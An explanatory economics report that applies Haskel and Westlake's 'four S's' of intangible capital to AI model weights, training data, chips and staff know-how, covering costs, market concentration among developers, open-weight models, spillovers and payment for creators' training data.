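# Stian Westlake's "four S's" of intangible capital and the economics of AI models and data

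## The four properties and the parts of an AI system

The "four S's" are scalability, sunkenness, spillovers and synergies. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, and Stian Westlake, who heads the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, use these four properties to distinguish intangible capital from tangible capital. Capital is anything a business or government spends money on now for a lasting benefit. Buildings, machines and computer chips are tangible capital because they have a physical form. Intangible capital, which has no physical form, includes software, data, research, designs, brands and ways of organising a firm, so it also includes AI companies' models and datasets.

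Haskel and Westlake deserve equal credit for the framework, which they set out in *Capitalism without Capital* (2017). In *Restarting the Future* (2022), they used it to explain why growth has been slow since the financial crisis. Schwartz (2023), in *Accounting for intangibles*, counts the two books among the most influential policy works on the knowledge economy. Westlake previously ran the Royal Statistical Society and advised three UK science ministers, according to Nuffield College's profile *Stian Westlake*.

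Company accounts measure intangible capital poorly. Haskel and Westlake report that in 2006 the stock market valued Microsoft at about $250 billion, while its balance sheet showed assets of about $70 billion, of which $60 billion was cash and other financial holdings. Plant and equipment came to $3 billion, roughly 1% of the market value. By 2022, firms in general were investing about £1.15 in intangibles for every £1 in tangibles, Haskel said in the Productivity Institute's podcast episode *Restarting the Future* (2022).

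### Four tendencies

Scalability means that a firm can use one asset in many places at once without buying it again. Westlake's example is Uber, which can use the same scheduling algorithms in each new city, while a taxi firm that owns its cars has to buy or lease more of them.

Sunkenness means that a firm can recover little of its investment by selling the asset if the business fails. Farago (2018), in a review of *Capitalism without Capital*, retells how the British music company EMI used the proceeds of Beatles records to develop the CT scanner. EMI later left the business and recovered very little of what it had put into research, expertise and brand. By contrast, an owner can recover much of the investment in an airport. When the owner of Stansted had to sell it, accountants valued the runway, the terminal and the car parks, and the airport sold in 2013 for £1.5 billion, close to their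 figure.

Spillovers are the benefits of an investment that go to people or firms that did not pay for it. General Electric and Siemens, for example, took up EMI's scanner technology and built successful businesses on it. Patents and copyright keep some of these benefits with the investor, but seldom all of them.

Synergies are the extra value that assets have when a firm uses them together. Haskel likes to cite the wheeled suitcase. Wheels and suitcases were both old, but nobody combined them until the 1970s.

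The four properties are tendencies of intangible assets, which are defined by their lack of physical form. Westlake told the Productivity Institute only that tangible assets generally have the properties "less so". Haskel gives the example of lighthouses, which are tangible but came to have large spillovers. Early lighthouses cast so little light that a port could pay for one out of docking fees. The Fresnel lens then threw the beam many miles out to sea, where ships that never docked could steer by it for free. Conversely, a luxury brand is intangible, but its owner cannot stretch it to cover household cleaning products. The fact that AI is intangible therefore does not imply that it scales, and each part of an AI system needs to be checked against each property.

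Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues (2022) reach similar results from a simpler starting point in *The Economics of Intangible Capital*. They argue that an intangible is information, which has to be stored in something, such as a computer, a document or a person's memory. A firm can use the same intangible in several places at once by making copies, a property they call non-rivalry in use. But competitors can often make copies too, so the owner has trouble keeping them from using it, which they call limited excludability.

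Scalability follows from non-rivalry, and spillovers follow from limited excludability. Sunkenness follows in part, because outside investors struggle to value knowledge held by key employees or accept it as collateral. Synergies between different intangibles do not seem to follow from either feature, so Haskel and Westlake's longer list is still useful.

Crouzet and colleagues model both features as numbers from 0 to 1. When non-rivalry is 0, an intangible is like a truck, which cannot serve two routes at once. When it is 1, the firm can use its whole stock of the intangible in every line of business at the same time, as it can with payroll software. In between, using more of it in one place reduces the amount available elsewhere, but by less than one for one.

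The firm first decides how much to invest in the intangible, then how widely to operate and how much of its knowledge to write down, and finally how much physical capital to rent. The second choice involves a trade-off, because knowledge on paper or in software can serve many more sites than knowledge in one founder's head but is also much easier to imitate. This leads to a result that Crouzet and colleagues call surprising. If firms cannot keep copiers out, they may underinvest most in the intangibles that scale best, because most of the benefit of scale then goes to others. This result is directly relevant to AI, where the most valuable asset is a file.

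### The parts of an AI system

The table below is this report's own application of Haskel and Westlake's definitions to AI. They did not develop the framework for that purpose. AI appears in none of the eleven chapter titles of *Capitalism without Capital*. When Westlake discussed the second book with the Productivity Institute, AI came up only in passing, as one of the technologies for which people in the industry were looking for the right form of governance.

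A system such as a chatbot is built around model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Training sets these weights, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Both need code, chips, electricity and people who know how to do the work, and training also needs data.

| Part | Kind of capital | Scalability | Sunkenness | Spillovers | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
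| Model weights | Intangible | High, given enough chips | High once a better model appears | Large if the developer publishes them, smaller if it keeps them secret | Strong, with code, chips and products |
| Training data | Intangible | High, less so for narrow subjects | Varies with how general the data are | Large | Strong, with other data and with code |
| Code | Intangible | High | High where it fits one firm's systems | Moderate | Strong |
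| Staff know-how | Intangible | Low | High, since it leaves with the staff | Large when people change jobs | Strong |
| Chips | Tangible | None | Lower, since a buyer can reuse them | Small | Strong, with weights and code |
| Power | Tangible plant; the electricity is a running cost | None | Lower where other customers want the supply | Small | Essential, but replaceable by other power |

Of the parts of an AI system, model weights come closest to a pure intangible. A developer can copy them exactly and run the copies in many data centres at once, and no copy wears out. Weights do become obsolete, however. Crouzet and colleagues note that intangibles depreciate only through obsolescence, and that it can happen abruptly.

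The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, speaking alongside Haskel and Westlake in 2022, said that databases show all four properties, "big time". She added that they are a public good, and that the habit of treating them as a company's exclusive property limits how much the economy benefits from them. The scalability of data has limits, however. In an example from Crouzet and colleagues, data about spending on luxuries will not help a firm plan its stocks of cleaning products. A collection of legal documents would probably do similarly little for a model that predicts the weather.

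Know-how is harder to copy than the other intangibles. An engineer who understands why a training run failed cannot be in two laboratories at once, and engineers usually cannot pass on all of their understanding to colleagues. Firms can write part of it down, at the risk that Crouzet and colleagues describe. An AI company's two most valuable intangibles, its model weights and the skill of making them, may therefore be near opposite ends of the scale of non-rivalry, because the company can copy the weights in full but the skill only slowly and in part.

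Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, start from the example of facial recognition, which improved because faster computers ran better software over larger databases. They therefore model AI as a bundle of one tangible asset, hardware, and two intangible ones, software and databases.

Next they ask how long the benefits last. Spending that a firm uses up in a year or so is a running cost, like air conditioning. Spending on an algorithm that yields useful information for several years is investment, and it adds to a stock of capital that loses a fixed share of its value each year:

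stock this year = investment this year + (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year

The stock then enters an equation for the growth of output:

growth of output = (labour's share × growth of labour) + (tangible capital's share × growth of tangible capital) + (intangible capital's share × growth of intangible capital) + growth of efficiency

Each share is the fraction of total output that the input earns. Chips count as tangible capital, and software and databases as intangible capital. Spillovers have no term of their own and are included in the last one, together with technical progress, which makes them hard to identify. Gaps in the statistics add to the difficulty. National accounts count hardware as investment, and most rich countries had added software by 2000. Corrado and colleagues call the treatment of databases "very uneven", and the accounts leave out staff training and the redesign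 of business processes. Some AI spending therefore never appears as investment, which makes its effect on productivity harder to measure.

The bundle fits the AI of 2026 imperfectly. It has no separate entry for weights, which are neither a written program nor a compiled database. They fit best under computerised information, Corrado and colleagues' heading for software and databases, while the invention of new algorithms goes under research. By the test of duration, the cost of training a model that its developer replaces within a year looks, taken alone, more like a running cost than an investment, although much of the data, code and know-how behind the model passes to its successor. The equation also assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it contributes. That assumption is doubtful for frontier developers, the few companies that build models at or near the highest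 level of capability.

### The physical side of AI

AI runs on enormous quantities of physical equipment, which is an obvious objection to this analysis. However, that equipment appears minor in the figures that Corrado and colleagues collected.

| Company | Tangible capital | Research spending, capitalised | Market value, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $20 billion | $53 billion | $719 billion |
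| Microsoft | $5 billion | $85 billion | $703 billion |
| Facebook | $11 billion | $14 billion | $464 billion |

Tangible capital comes to less than 3% of market value in every row, but these figures do not show how much physical capital the same companies need in 2026. Corrado and colleagues give no year for the tangible figures, and the market values predate the boom in data centres for large language models. The figures describe companies that sold advertising and office software. Even for 2018, the gap between the columns is not a measure of intangible capital, because some of it may be the value of monopoly profits. Crouzet and colleagues warn that the two are hard to separate.

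The economist Michael Roberts applies the objection to intangibles in general, arguing in *Intangibles rely on tangibles* (2025) that investment in them delivers more profit only if accompanied by investment in tangibles. He quotes the journalist Ed Conway, who points out that without concrete, copper and fibre optics there would be no data centres, electricity or internet. Roberts adds that much intangible spending, such as on branding, creates no new value and only shifts profits from small firms to large ones. He also notes that profitability in the major economies is generally lower than in the late 1990s, even though intangibles have grown since then.

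This is a sound reply to the claim that intangibles will replace tangibles, but Westlake does not make that claim. In The New Bazaar's podcast episode *The intangible economy* (2022), he said that tangibles still matter and that only the relative share has shifted. His example was German machine-tool makers, which do well because their research, product design and supply chains are so good. On this view, the need for physical capital is itself a synergy, and a data centre full of chips is worth little to an AI company without a good model to run on it.

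Roberts's point is a stronger objection to scalability. Uber can enter a new city without buying cars because the drivers bring their own. An AI developer can likewise rent chips from a cloud company, which puts the tangible capital on another firm's balance sheet. But somebody still has to install the chips, and the developer pays for them through the rent. In the model of Crouzet and colleagues, a firm can rent as much physical capital as it likes at a constant price. That is reasonable for an ordinary firm, which is small relative to the market for desks and delivery vans, but doubtful for companies whose demand may be large enough to raise the price of chips or exhaust the local electricity supply. The cost of serving one more customer may then rise as the developer grows, even though an extra copy of the weights costs almost nothing.

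None of this changes the classification, since weights are information wherever they run. But AI scales less freely than an operating manual or a brand does, because each answer uses electricity and chip time.

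## Scalability and sunk costs: why a few firms lead and whether they last

Training a model costs the same however many people go on to use it, while the cost of inference grows with every answer. A developer's average cost is therefore:

average cost = F/q + c

F is the cost of training, q is the number of units served and c is the inference cost per unit. As a hypothetical example, suppose that F is $1 billion and c is $0.50, while an ordinary software product costs as much to develop but only $0.01 per unit to run.

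| Units served by the firm | Average cost, AI model | Average cost, ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.50 | $1.01 |
| 5 billion | $0.70 | $0.21 |
| 10 billion | $0.60 | $0.11 |

If one AI developer serves a market of 10 billion units, it pays $0.60 a unit. If two developers each train a model and serve 5 billion units, each pays $0.70 a unit, or 17% more. In ordinary software, the same split nearly doubles the average cost. Size lowers average cost less for an AI developer than for a software company because the AI developer has to pay for computing power every time its model answers.

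How much less depends on how large F is relative to the total inference bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before offering shares to the public, and they suggest that fixed costs are a larger share of the total than in the example. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A rival that did the same research for half as many customers would have computing costs per customer about 80% higher, close to the software case. This split is rough, however. Kahn also reports that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, which is inconsistent with these figures and first-half revenue of $16.3 billion.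 Much of the research spending is also for future models, but a developer that stops paying for the next model soon has an outdated one, so in practice F is a recurring cost.

The inference cost is not constant either. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals, though it also took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry as a whole was not buying enough computing to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies would probably spend nearly $700 billion that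 year. While the shortage lasts, c may rise with q, which would offset some of the benefit of spreading F.

### How concentrated the market is

OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. It cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion, which gives the two companies a little over half. Every other company dedicated to developing models was below $1 billion on the latest figures. Anthropic's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

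Other measures also show a few firms leading. The six leading Chinese companies together take in about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives the two companies' share among start-ups in May 2026, which excludes Google, probably the most serious rival to both. Computing power was spread more evenly than revenue. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with Anthropic well behind OpenAI. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI in revenue, so having the most chips evidently did not determine who would lead.

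Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) identified large economies of scale and scope that could tip the market towards a few firms. Yet the market it described in November 2024 was fiercely competitive. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 when users voted between pairs of answers. OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked developer's best.

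Korinek and Vipra thought that pricing was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the running cost. At that price, firms can't recover their fixed costs. In the example above, two developers that cut their prices to $0.50 would each lose the whole $1 billion they spent on training. Either some firms leave the market, or firms find a way to charge more than the running cost.

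By 2026 the leaders were charging more than c. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so firms were still competing on price. The shortage of chips may be one reason prices have not fallen further, since a firm gains little by undercutting a rival if it cannot serve the customers it would win.

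Fixed costs have grown quickly. Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, drew on estimates that the cost of training a leading model rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year between 2016 and 2023. At that rate, a single model would cost about $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which Martens, in *The tension between AI and productivity*, considers implausible. In a December 2024 talk summarised in Markus’ Academy's *The Incongruent Economics of AI*, he discussed treating AI as a global natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. He noted that developers were moving work from training to inference, for example by having models reason for longer before they answer. This holds down F and raises c in the formula, which weakens the advantage of size.

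Anthropic's revenue has so far kept up with its costs, though Martens doubted that revenue could do so on this path. The company's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's figures. But its revenue that quarter was about 12 times what it was a year earlier.

F is also partly the developer's choice. A developer with more customers can spread a larger training bill over them, buy a better model with it, and so attract more customers. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, and showed in 1991 that it can keep a market concentrated however large it grows. Sutton's account may explain the AI market better than the simple formula, which treats F as given and does not include quality.

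### Punctuated equilibrium

Westlake expects scalability to produce very large firms, but also expects challengers to replace them quickly. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Ben Yeoh on Then Do Better, he said that healthy competition in an intangible economy often looks less like many rivals side by side and more like what biologists call punctuated equilibrium. Dinosaurs rule for a very long time, then an asteroid hits and something else evolves to take their place. A leader that grew without having to buy more of its main asset is vulnerable to a challenger that can grow the same way with a better one. His example was Facebook, which might lose its dominance once children decided it was for old people. He added that challengers depend on risk capital, which a recession could cut off.

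In the July 2025 Works in Progress podcast episode *Stian Westlake on the intangible economy and paying for social science*, Westlake applied the idea to Google and OpenAI, with OpenAI as the challenger to a company that had long dominated its market. He conceded that nobody can prove that a dominant firm will be displaced, and that total lock-in would cast doubt on his view. This concession matters because without it he could explain away any period of dominance, however long, by saying that displacement was still to come.

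Leadership among AI developers has changed hands. Anthropic briefly topped the users' ranking in March 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By the summer it had also passed OpenAI in reported revenue. That lead is contested, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, points to OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue.

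These changes support Westlake's claim that a challenger can grow very fast, but they fit the rest of his description less well. Punctuated equilibrium requires long periods of stability, and no developer has held the technical lead in AI for long. OpenAI also did not decline when Anthropic overtook it, as its revenue roughly tripled that year. So far, the same few firms seem to keep overtaking one another. The four developers that led Korinek and Vipra's ranking in 2024 were all among the five that Epoch AI counted at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, and the fifth, Meta, was already in the top ten in 2024. However, a few years is too short a period to test a theory about firms that dominate for decades.

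Google is a harder test, because incumbents can see a challenger coming and spend money to stop it. Davies, in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy* (2026), discusses Google's plan to turn its search page into an AI-driven search box. Suppose a monopolist earns profits of 100, which will fall to 50 if it does nothing and to 90 if it invests. The investment is worth making if it costs less than the 40 it saves, even though profits fall either way and a company with no monopoly to protect would have no reason to make it. Davies does not judge whether AI developers have lasting advantages. But if he is right about the incumbents, they may survive, and independent developers will face competitors willing to pay for models without expecting a normal return.

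Analysts agree less about what protects the developers themselves. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Fortune (2025) that models had become commodities and that access to capital was their makers' main protection. Catalini's *Surviving the AI Moatpocalypse* similarly argues that the premium for having the best model may be fleeting, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) agrees that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of only six to 12 months, but expects customers to stay because companies have built Anthropic's coding tool into their systems for testing and releasing software.

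Anthropic's contracts give some reason to doubt this. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. It has been offering discounts for multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which it would have less need to do if switching were already very hard.

### Equity, debt and collateral

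If challengers depend on risk capital, it matters who will supply it. Westlake told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in April 2025 that, because the costs of intangibles are sunk, firms that rely on them need equity more than debt (*Financing and Scaling UK science and technology*, 2025).

For example, suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a venture that has a one in five chance of failing. If the bank would recover nothing after a failure, it has to charge 25% interest to break even, since 80% of $1.25 billion is $1 billion. If it could sell the failed venture's assets for $700 million, 7.5% would be enough. A shareholder can accept the risk of losing everything more easily than a lender can, because the shareholder's gains have no upper limit if the venture succeeds, whereas the lender gets only the agreed interest.

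Model weights are poor collateral. A bank cannot easily value them, few buyers could run and improve a frontier model, and the price depends on nobody else having a copy. Lenders can more easily resell chips and data centres, because a chip is a standard product that works equally well for another owner and a data centre comes with land and a power connection. For example, Smalera (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that a group of financiers was arranging a chip lease of about $36 billion for Anthropic in mid-2026. Smalera compiled the piece from press reports before the company published its accounts.

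Anthropic's other funding mostly fits Westlake's point. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers shares to the public. The company has also issued convertible notes, loans that holders can exchange for shares, so these lenders also share in the gains if the company succeeds. It does have an ordinary credit line, but a company with Anthropic's revenue can borrow against its income as well as its assets.

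Although Anthropic has raised equity, it still has fixed obligations. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. It owes much of the cloud spending even if customer usage is low, so these contracts would strain its finances in a downturn much as debt would.

Chips also have a weakness as collateral. In the 2022 interview, Westlake observed that in a deep recession every creditor tries to sell buildings and machines at once, so their prices collapse, while intangibles lose less value because they were hard to sell to begin with. A lender to an AI company is especially exposed to this problem, because the event most likely to make the borrower fail, a fall in demand for AI, would also flood the market with used chips.

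### How quickly a trained model loses value

Weights would be risky collateral even if a bank could sell them, because they become obsolete quickly. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion training run with about $167 million of computing after one year and about $28 million after two. No informed buyer would pay much more for the old weights than the cost of replacing them. This calculation holds the price of computing constant and assumes that the rival has the newer methods and suitable data and staff. If the methods stay secret, the old model keeps more of its value.

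Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of getting answers from existing models, so the estimate concerns c, while the sixfold figure concerns F. Better algorithms contribute to both, so multiplying the two figures would count some of the progress twice.

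A late follower's advantage is easy to overstate. If it spends $167 million on training and sells 5 billion units, its average cost is about $0.53 per unit, against $0.70 for the firm that trained first. But the first firm cannot recover the $1 billion it has already spent, so it will keep selling at any price above its running cost of $0.50. The follower cannot drive it out just by having trained more cheaply. The first firm can also use the new methods itself and spend its next $1 billion on a better model. Rapid progress can therefore destroy a model's value without displacing the company that made it, which may be why the same few companies have stayed at the frontier even as their models have been replaced.

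Some companies do fail. Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company said a buyer had won the auction for its platform, subject to court approval, with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation.

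Character.AI's fall in value is an imperfect test of sunkenness, though it looks like a textbook example. A valuation reflects hopes of future profit, not what investors spent. The company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, which would have hurt the business whatever kind of assets it had. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, and the company says that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer. In 2024, two years before the auction, Google paid to license the company's technology and hired its founders, so part of the value had already left and investors had received money for it. The $32 million is closer to the price of an app with adult users than to that of an AI model and the people who know how to build one.

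## Spillovers: who benefits from models and data without paying

Google paid for the technology it got from Character.AI, but firms often benefit from each other's investments without paying. Suppose a laboratory can spend 100 on a project that would earn it 80 and bring other people benefits worth 60. The total benefit would be 140, but the laboratory would lose 20, so it turns the project down. A public grant of 20 would let it break even and leave society 40 better off. In the 2025 Works in Progress episode, Westlake gave this as the standard reason for subsidising research and credited it to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

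Competition can instead lead firms to do too much research. Suppose the project costs 100 and earns the laboratory 110, of which 60 is profit taken from rivals. It also brings other people benefits worth 40. The laboratory goes ahead because it makes 10, although the total benefit to society is only 90. Economists call taking profit from rivals "business stealing". Firms do too much research when this effect is larger than the benefits to others, and too little when it is smaller.

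### What the measurements show

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, tried to separate the two effects, using data on 1,985 listed US companies from 1980 to 2015. Firms that patent in the same technologies probably learn from each other, while firms that sell in the same industries probably take each other's customers. For each firm, they added up the research of all the others, weighted by how close their technologies were:

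knowledge available to a firm = sum over all other firms of (technological closeness × research stock)

To capture competition, they built a second measure in the same way, from how much the markets firms sell in overlap. Rising demand could make neighbouring firms both do more research and become more productive, which would look like a spillover, so they used changes in research that came from differences in tax credits. They found large knowledge spillovers and a smaller business-stealing effect. By their rough estimate, an extra dollar of research returned 58% to society and 14% to the firm that spent it.

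Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that this method overstates how profitable research is for the firm, because it counts the full value of rivals' lost output as the innovator's gain. Okumura estimates that the social return for US firms in 2015 was 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 under the older method. Okumura takes the size of spillovers from earlier work by Bloom and others, so this estimate does not independently confirm that they are large. Okumura also finds that without spillovers, over 90% of the research by firms with less than 5% of their market would return less to society than it cost.

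Evidence on intangibles as a whole is weaker. Van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, in *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?* (2024), compared 1996–2007 with 2011–2019 in nine EU countries, the UK and the US. They tested whether efficiency, the last term in the growth equation above, grew faster in industries where intangible capital per hour worked grew faster. In the EU, they found this pattern in the first period, but in the second they found it only for research, software and data. In the US, they found no positive effect in either period, and a negative one after 2011 for intangibles such as branding and training. They call these results preliminary and warn that their method may understate the effect.

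The two sets of findings are compatible because Van Ark and colleagues study many intangibles besides research and test only for effects within the industry that invests. If better software made shops more efficient, their test would not link the gain to the software industry. Neither dataset covers the period of large language models, and a patent-based measure would miss knowledge that spreads when a developer publishes a model anyway.

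### How knowledge leaves an AI developer

Applied to AI, the idea of spillovers covers at least five routes.

| Route | What others get | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and results | Often the code, the data and the small adjustments that make a method work |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including knowledge of what failed | Weights, data, code and the rest of the team |
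| Imitation of products | Features, and evidence that customers want them | The model behind the product |
| Open-weight models | The weights themselves | Usually the training data and the way the developer prepared them |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | Weights, training data and code |

Unlike the other routes, a staff move means a loss for the first employer. A laboratory still has a paper or product that others copy, but it has to replace an engineer who leaves. The new employer pays the engineer, not the laboratory that paid for the lessons. The speakers on Works in Progress thought knowledge still passes most easily between people who meet, which is one reason firms that rely on intangibles cluster in cities.

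Companies can imitate a product without access to the original. Schwartz's example is Meta, which copied Snapchat's main features after Snapchat's owner refused to sell the company. Similarly, when an AI developer shows that customers will pay for a coding assistant, every rival learns what to build next, although each still needs a model good enough to run it.

A company gives away the most when it publishes its model's weights. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Other companies also earn money by running open models for customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume that went through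 OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March.

Even so, an outsider who has the weights can run and adapt a model but can't easily make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. There are exceptions outside that sample, such as a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

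In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. Nothing spills over if the developer uses its own model this way to make a small one that is cheap to run. But a competitor that distills the model acquires abilities that the first developer paid to create. The competitor may pay for the answers, but the price is set for customers who want to use them and may be less than they are worth as training material. The copy is partial because the new model learns only from the kinds of answers collected. The competitor also still needs a base model, computing power and people who can train it.

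### How far behind open-weight models are

If these routes work well, open-weight models should stay close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that they have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in ability was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

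Open-weight models are further behind the frontier on some abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks in October 2026. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

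The measured lag also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores probably overstate how well open models perform, so the true lag may be longer than four months.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Semafor reported that it was narrowing in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had found in June that the overall gap was slightly wider than in October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time.

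A short lag does not prove that followers copied the leader's outputs. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a sixth each year, as estimated above, it falls to about 55% in four months. A follower that knows the newer methods could then catch up with little more than half the original computing, without using the leader's outputs. Some of that saving is a spillover, because many of the methods came from other laboratories, but we cannot tell from the length of the lag how much followers gained from newer methods and how much from copying outputs.

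### Why companies invest anyway

AI companies spend enormous sums even though rivals may be able to catch up within months, partly because the total benefits are so large that a small share can be profitable. A company that spends 100 to create a benefit worth 1,000, and keeps only a fifth of it, still earns 200. The argument for public funding can still hold, because it compares private investment with what would be best for society. The same company would turn down a project that cost 100 and was worth 400, because its fifth would be only 80.

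A second reason is that secrecy delays rivals, and a lead of a few months can be worth a lot. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $23 billion every four months. It would not lose all of that if an equally good open model were available from the first day, but even a fraction would pay for a lot of research.

Price comparisons suggest the protection is limited. In one test of web page design reported by 凤凰网, the open-weight GLM-5.2, which lists at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which lists at $50. But many customers still pay the higher price, so they presumably see differences that this test does not measure.

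The third reason, business stealing, weakens the case for subsidy. Some of the income a developer hopes to earn from a better model would otherwise have gone to its rivals. The search monopolist in Davies's example also invests to save 40 of its own profit, whether or not anybody else gains. If several companies spend billions on similar models mainly to win each other's customers, they may together spend more than the improvement is worth. Lucking and colleagues found that spillovers outweighed this effect among US companies in general, but the result could be different in a market with a few leaders and very similar products.

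Public money is therefore easiest to justify for work whose benefits spread widely and that takes little business from anyone. The Swiss model is one candidate. Another is speech technology for te reo Māori, which a small New Zealand broadcaster has been building even though, as Mozilla notes, the language has almost no commercial market. A subsidy to a frontier developer that keeps its results secret would produce fewer spillovers, and might mostly help it take customers from its competitors.

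### Writers, artists and training data

AI developers also benefit from spillovers when they use material produced by writers, artists and musicians, often without paying. Westlake cited this in 2025 on Works in Progress as an example of how hard it is to get intellectual property right. He said people need to own what they make, because without any such rights they would make less of it. But intangibles also gain value when combined, and combining them is easier when the rights are somewhat weaker.

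He thought that if the creative industries alone set the terms, developers would either be unable to train on creative work or have to pay an exorbitant price, chosen by people who might not know what the market would bear. He said there was a lack of institutions to settle the terms, such as copyright exchanges. In his view, governments were probably good at creating institutions in the 1850s and are less good at it now.

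A hypothetical book shows what such an exchange would have to do. The book costs 50 to write, earns 60 from readers and is worth 20 to AI developers as training material. The author will write it whether or not the developers pay. Suppose AI answers then replace a quarter of the sales, so that the book earns only 45. The author would lose 5 and so would not write it, although the book is still worth at least 65 to readers and developers together. A fee between 5 and 20 would leave both sides better off, but developers would not train on the book if the fee were above 20. If negotiating the licence costs 30, there is also no deal. An exchange with standard terms could help by reducing that cost.

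The creators' main economic argument is that people who cannot collect enough of the benefit of their work will do less of it. Laboratories use the same argument to ask for public funding. Authors may be worse off than a laboratory whose research leaks, because the product their work helps to build can compete with them for the same readers. Westlake's worry about one side setting the price applies equally to developers, since a developer that trains on a book without asking has set the price alone, at zero. Creators need a right to refuse before they can bargain, and only bargaining would reveal what price the market will bear.

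Control over data can also increase its supply. The Māori broadcaster works under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and some of those communities might not have contributed on other terms.

The case for payment is weaker for works that already exist. Their costs are sunk, so paying now cannot affect whether they were written, though it may reassure people deciding whether to write something new. Whether past authors deserve payment is mainly a question of fairness, and Westlake thinks people's moral intuitions about it are "all over the place".

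The value of a single book is also hard to determine. A model trained without it would be almost exactly as good, so an author bargaining alone can ask for very little, whereas all authors together could demand nearly the whole value of the model because it could not exist without text. An exchange would therefore have to decide how authors may bargain, and that choice would largely determine the price.

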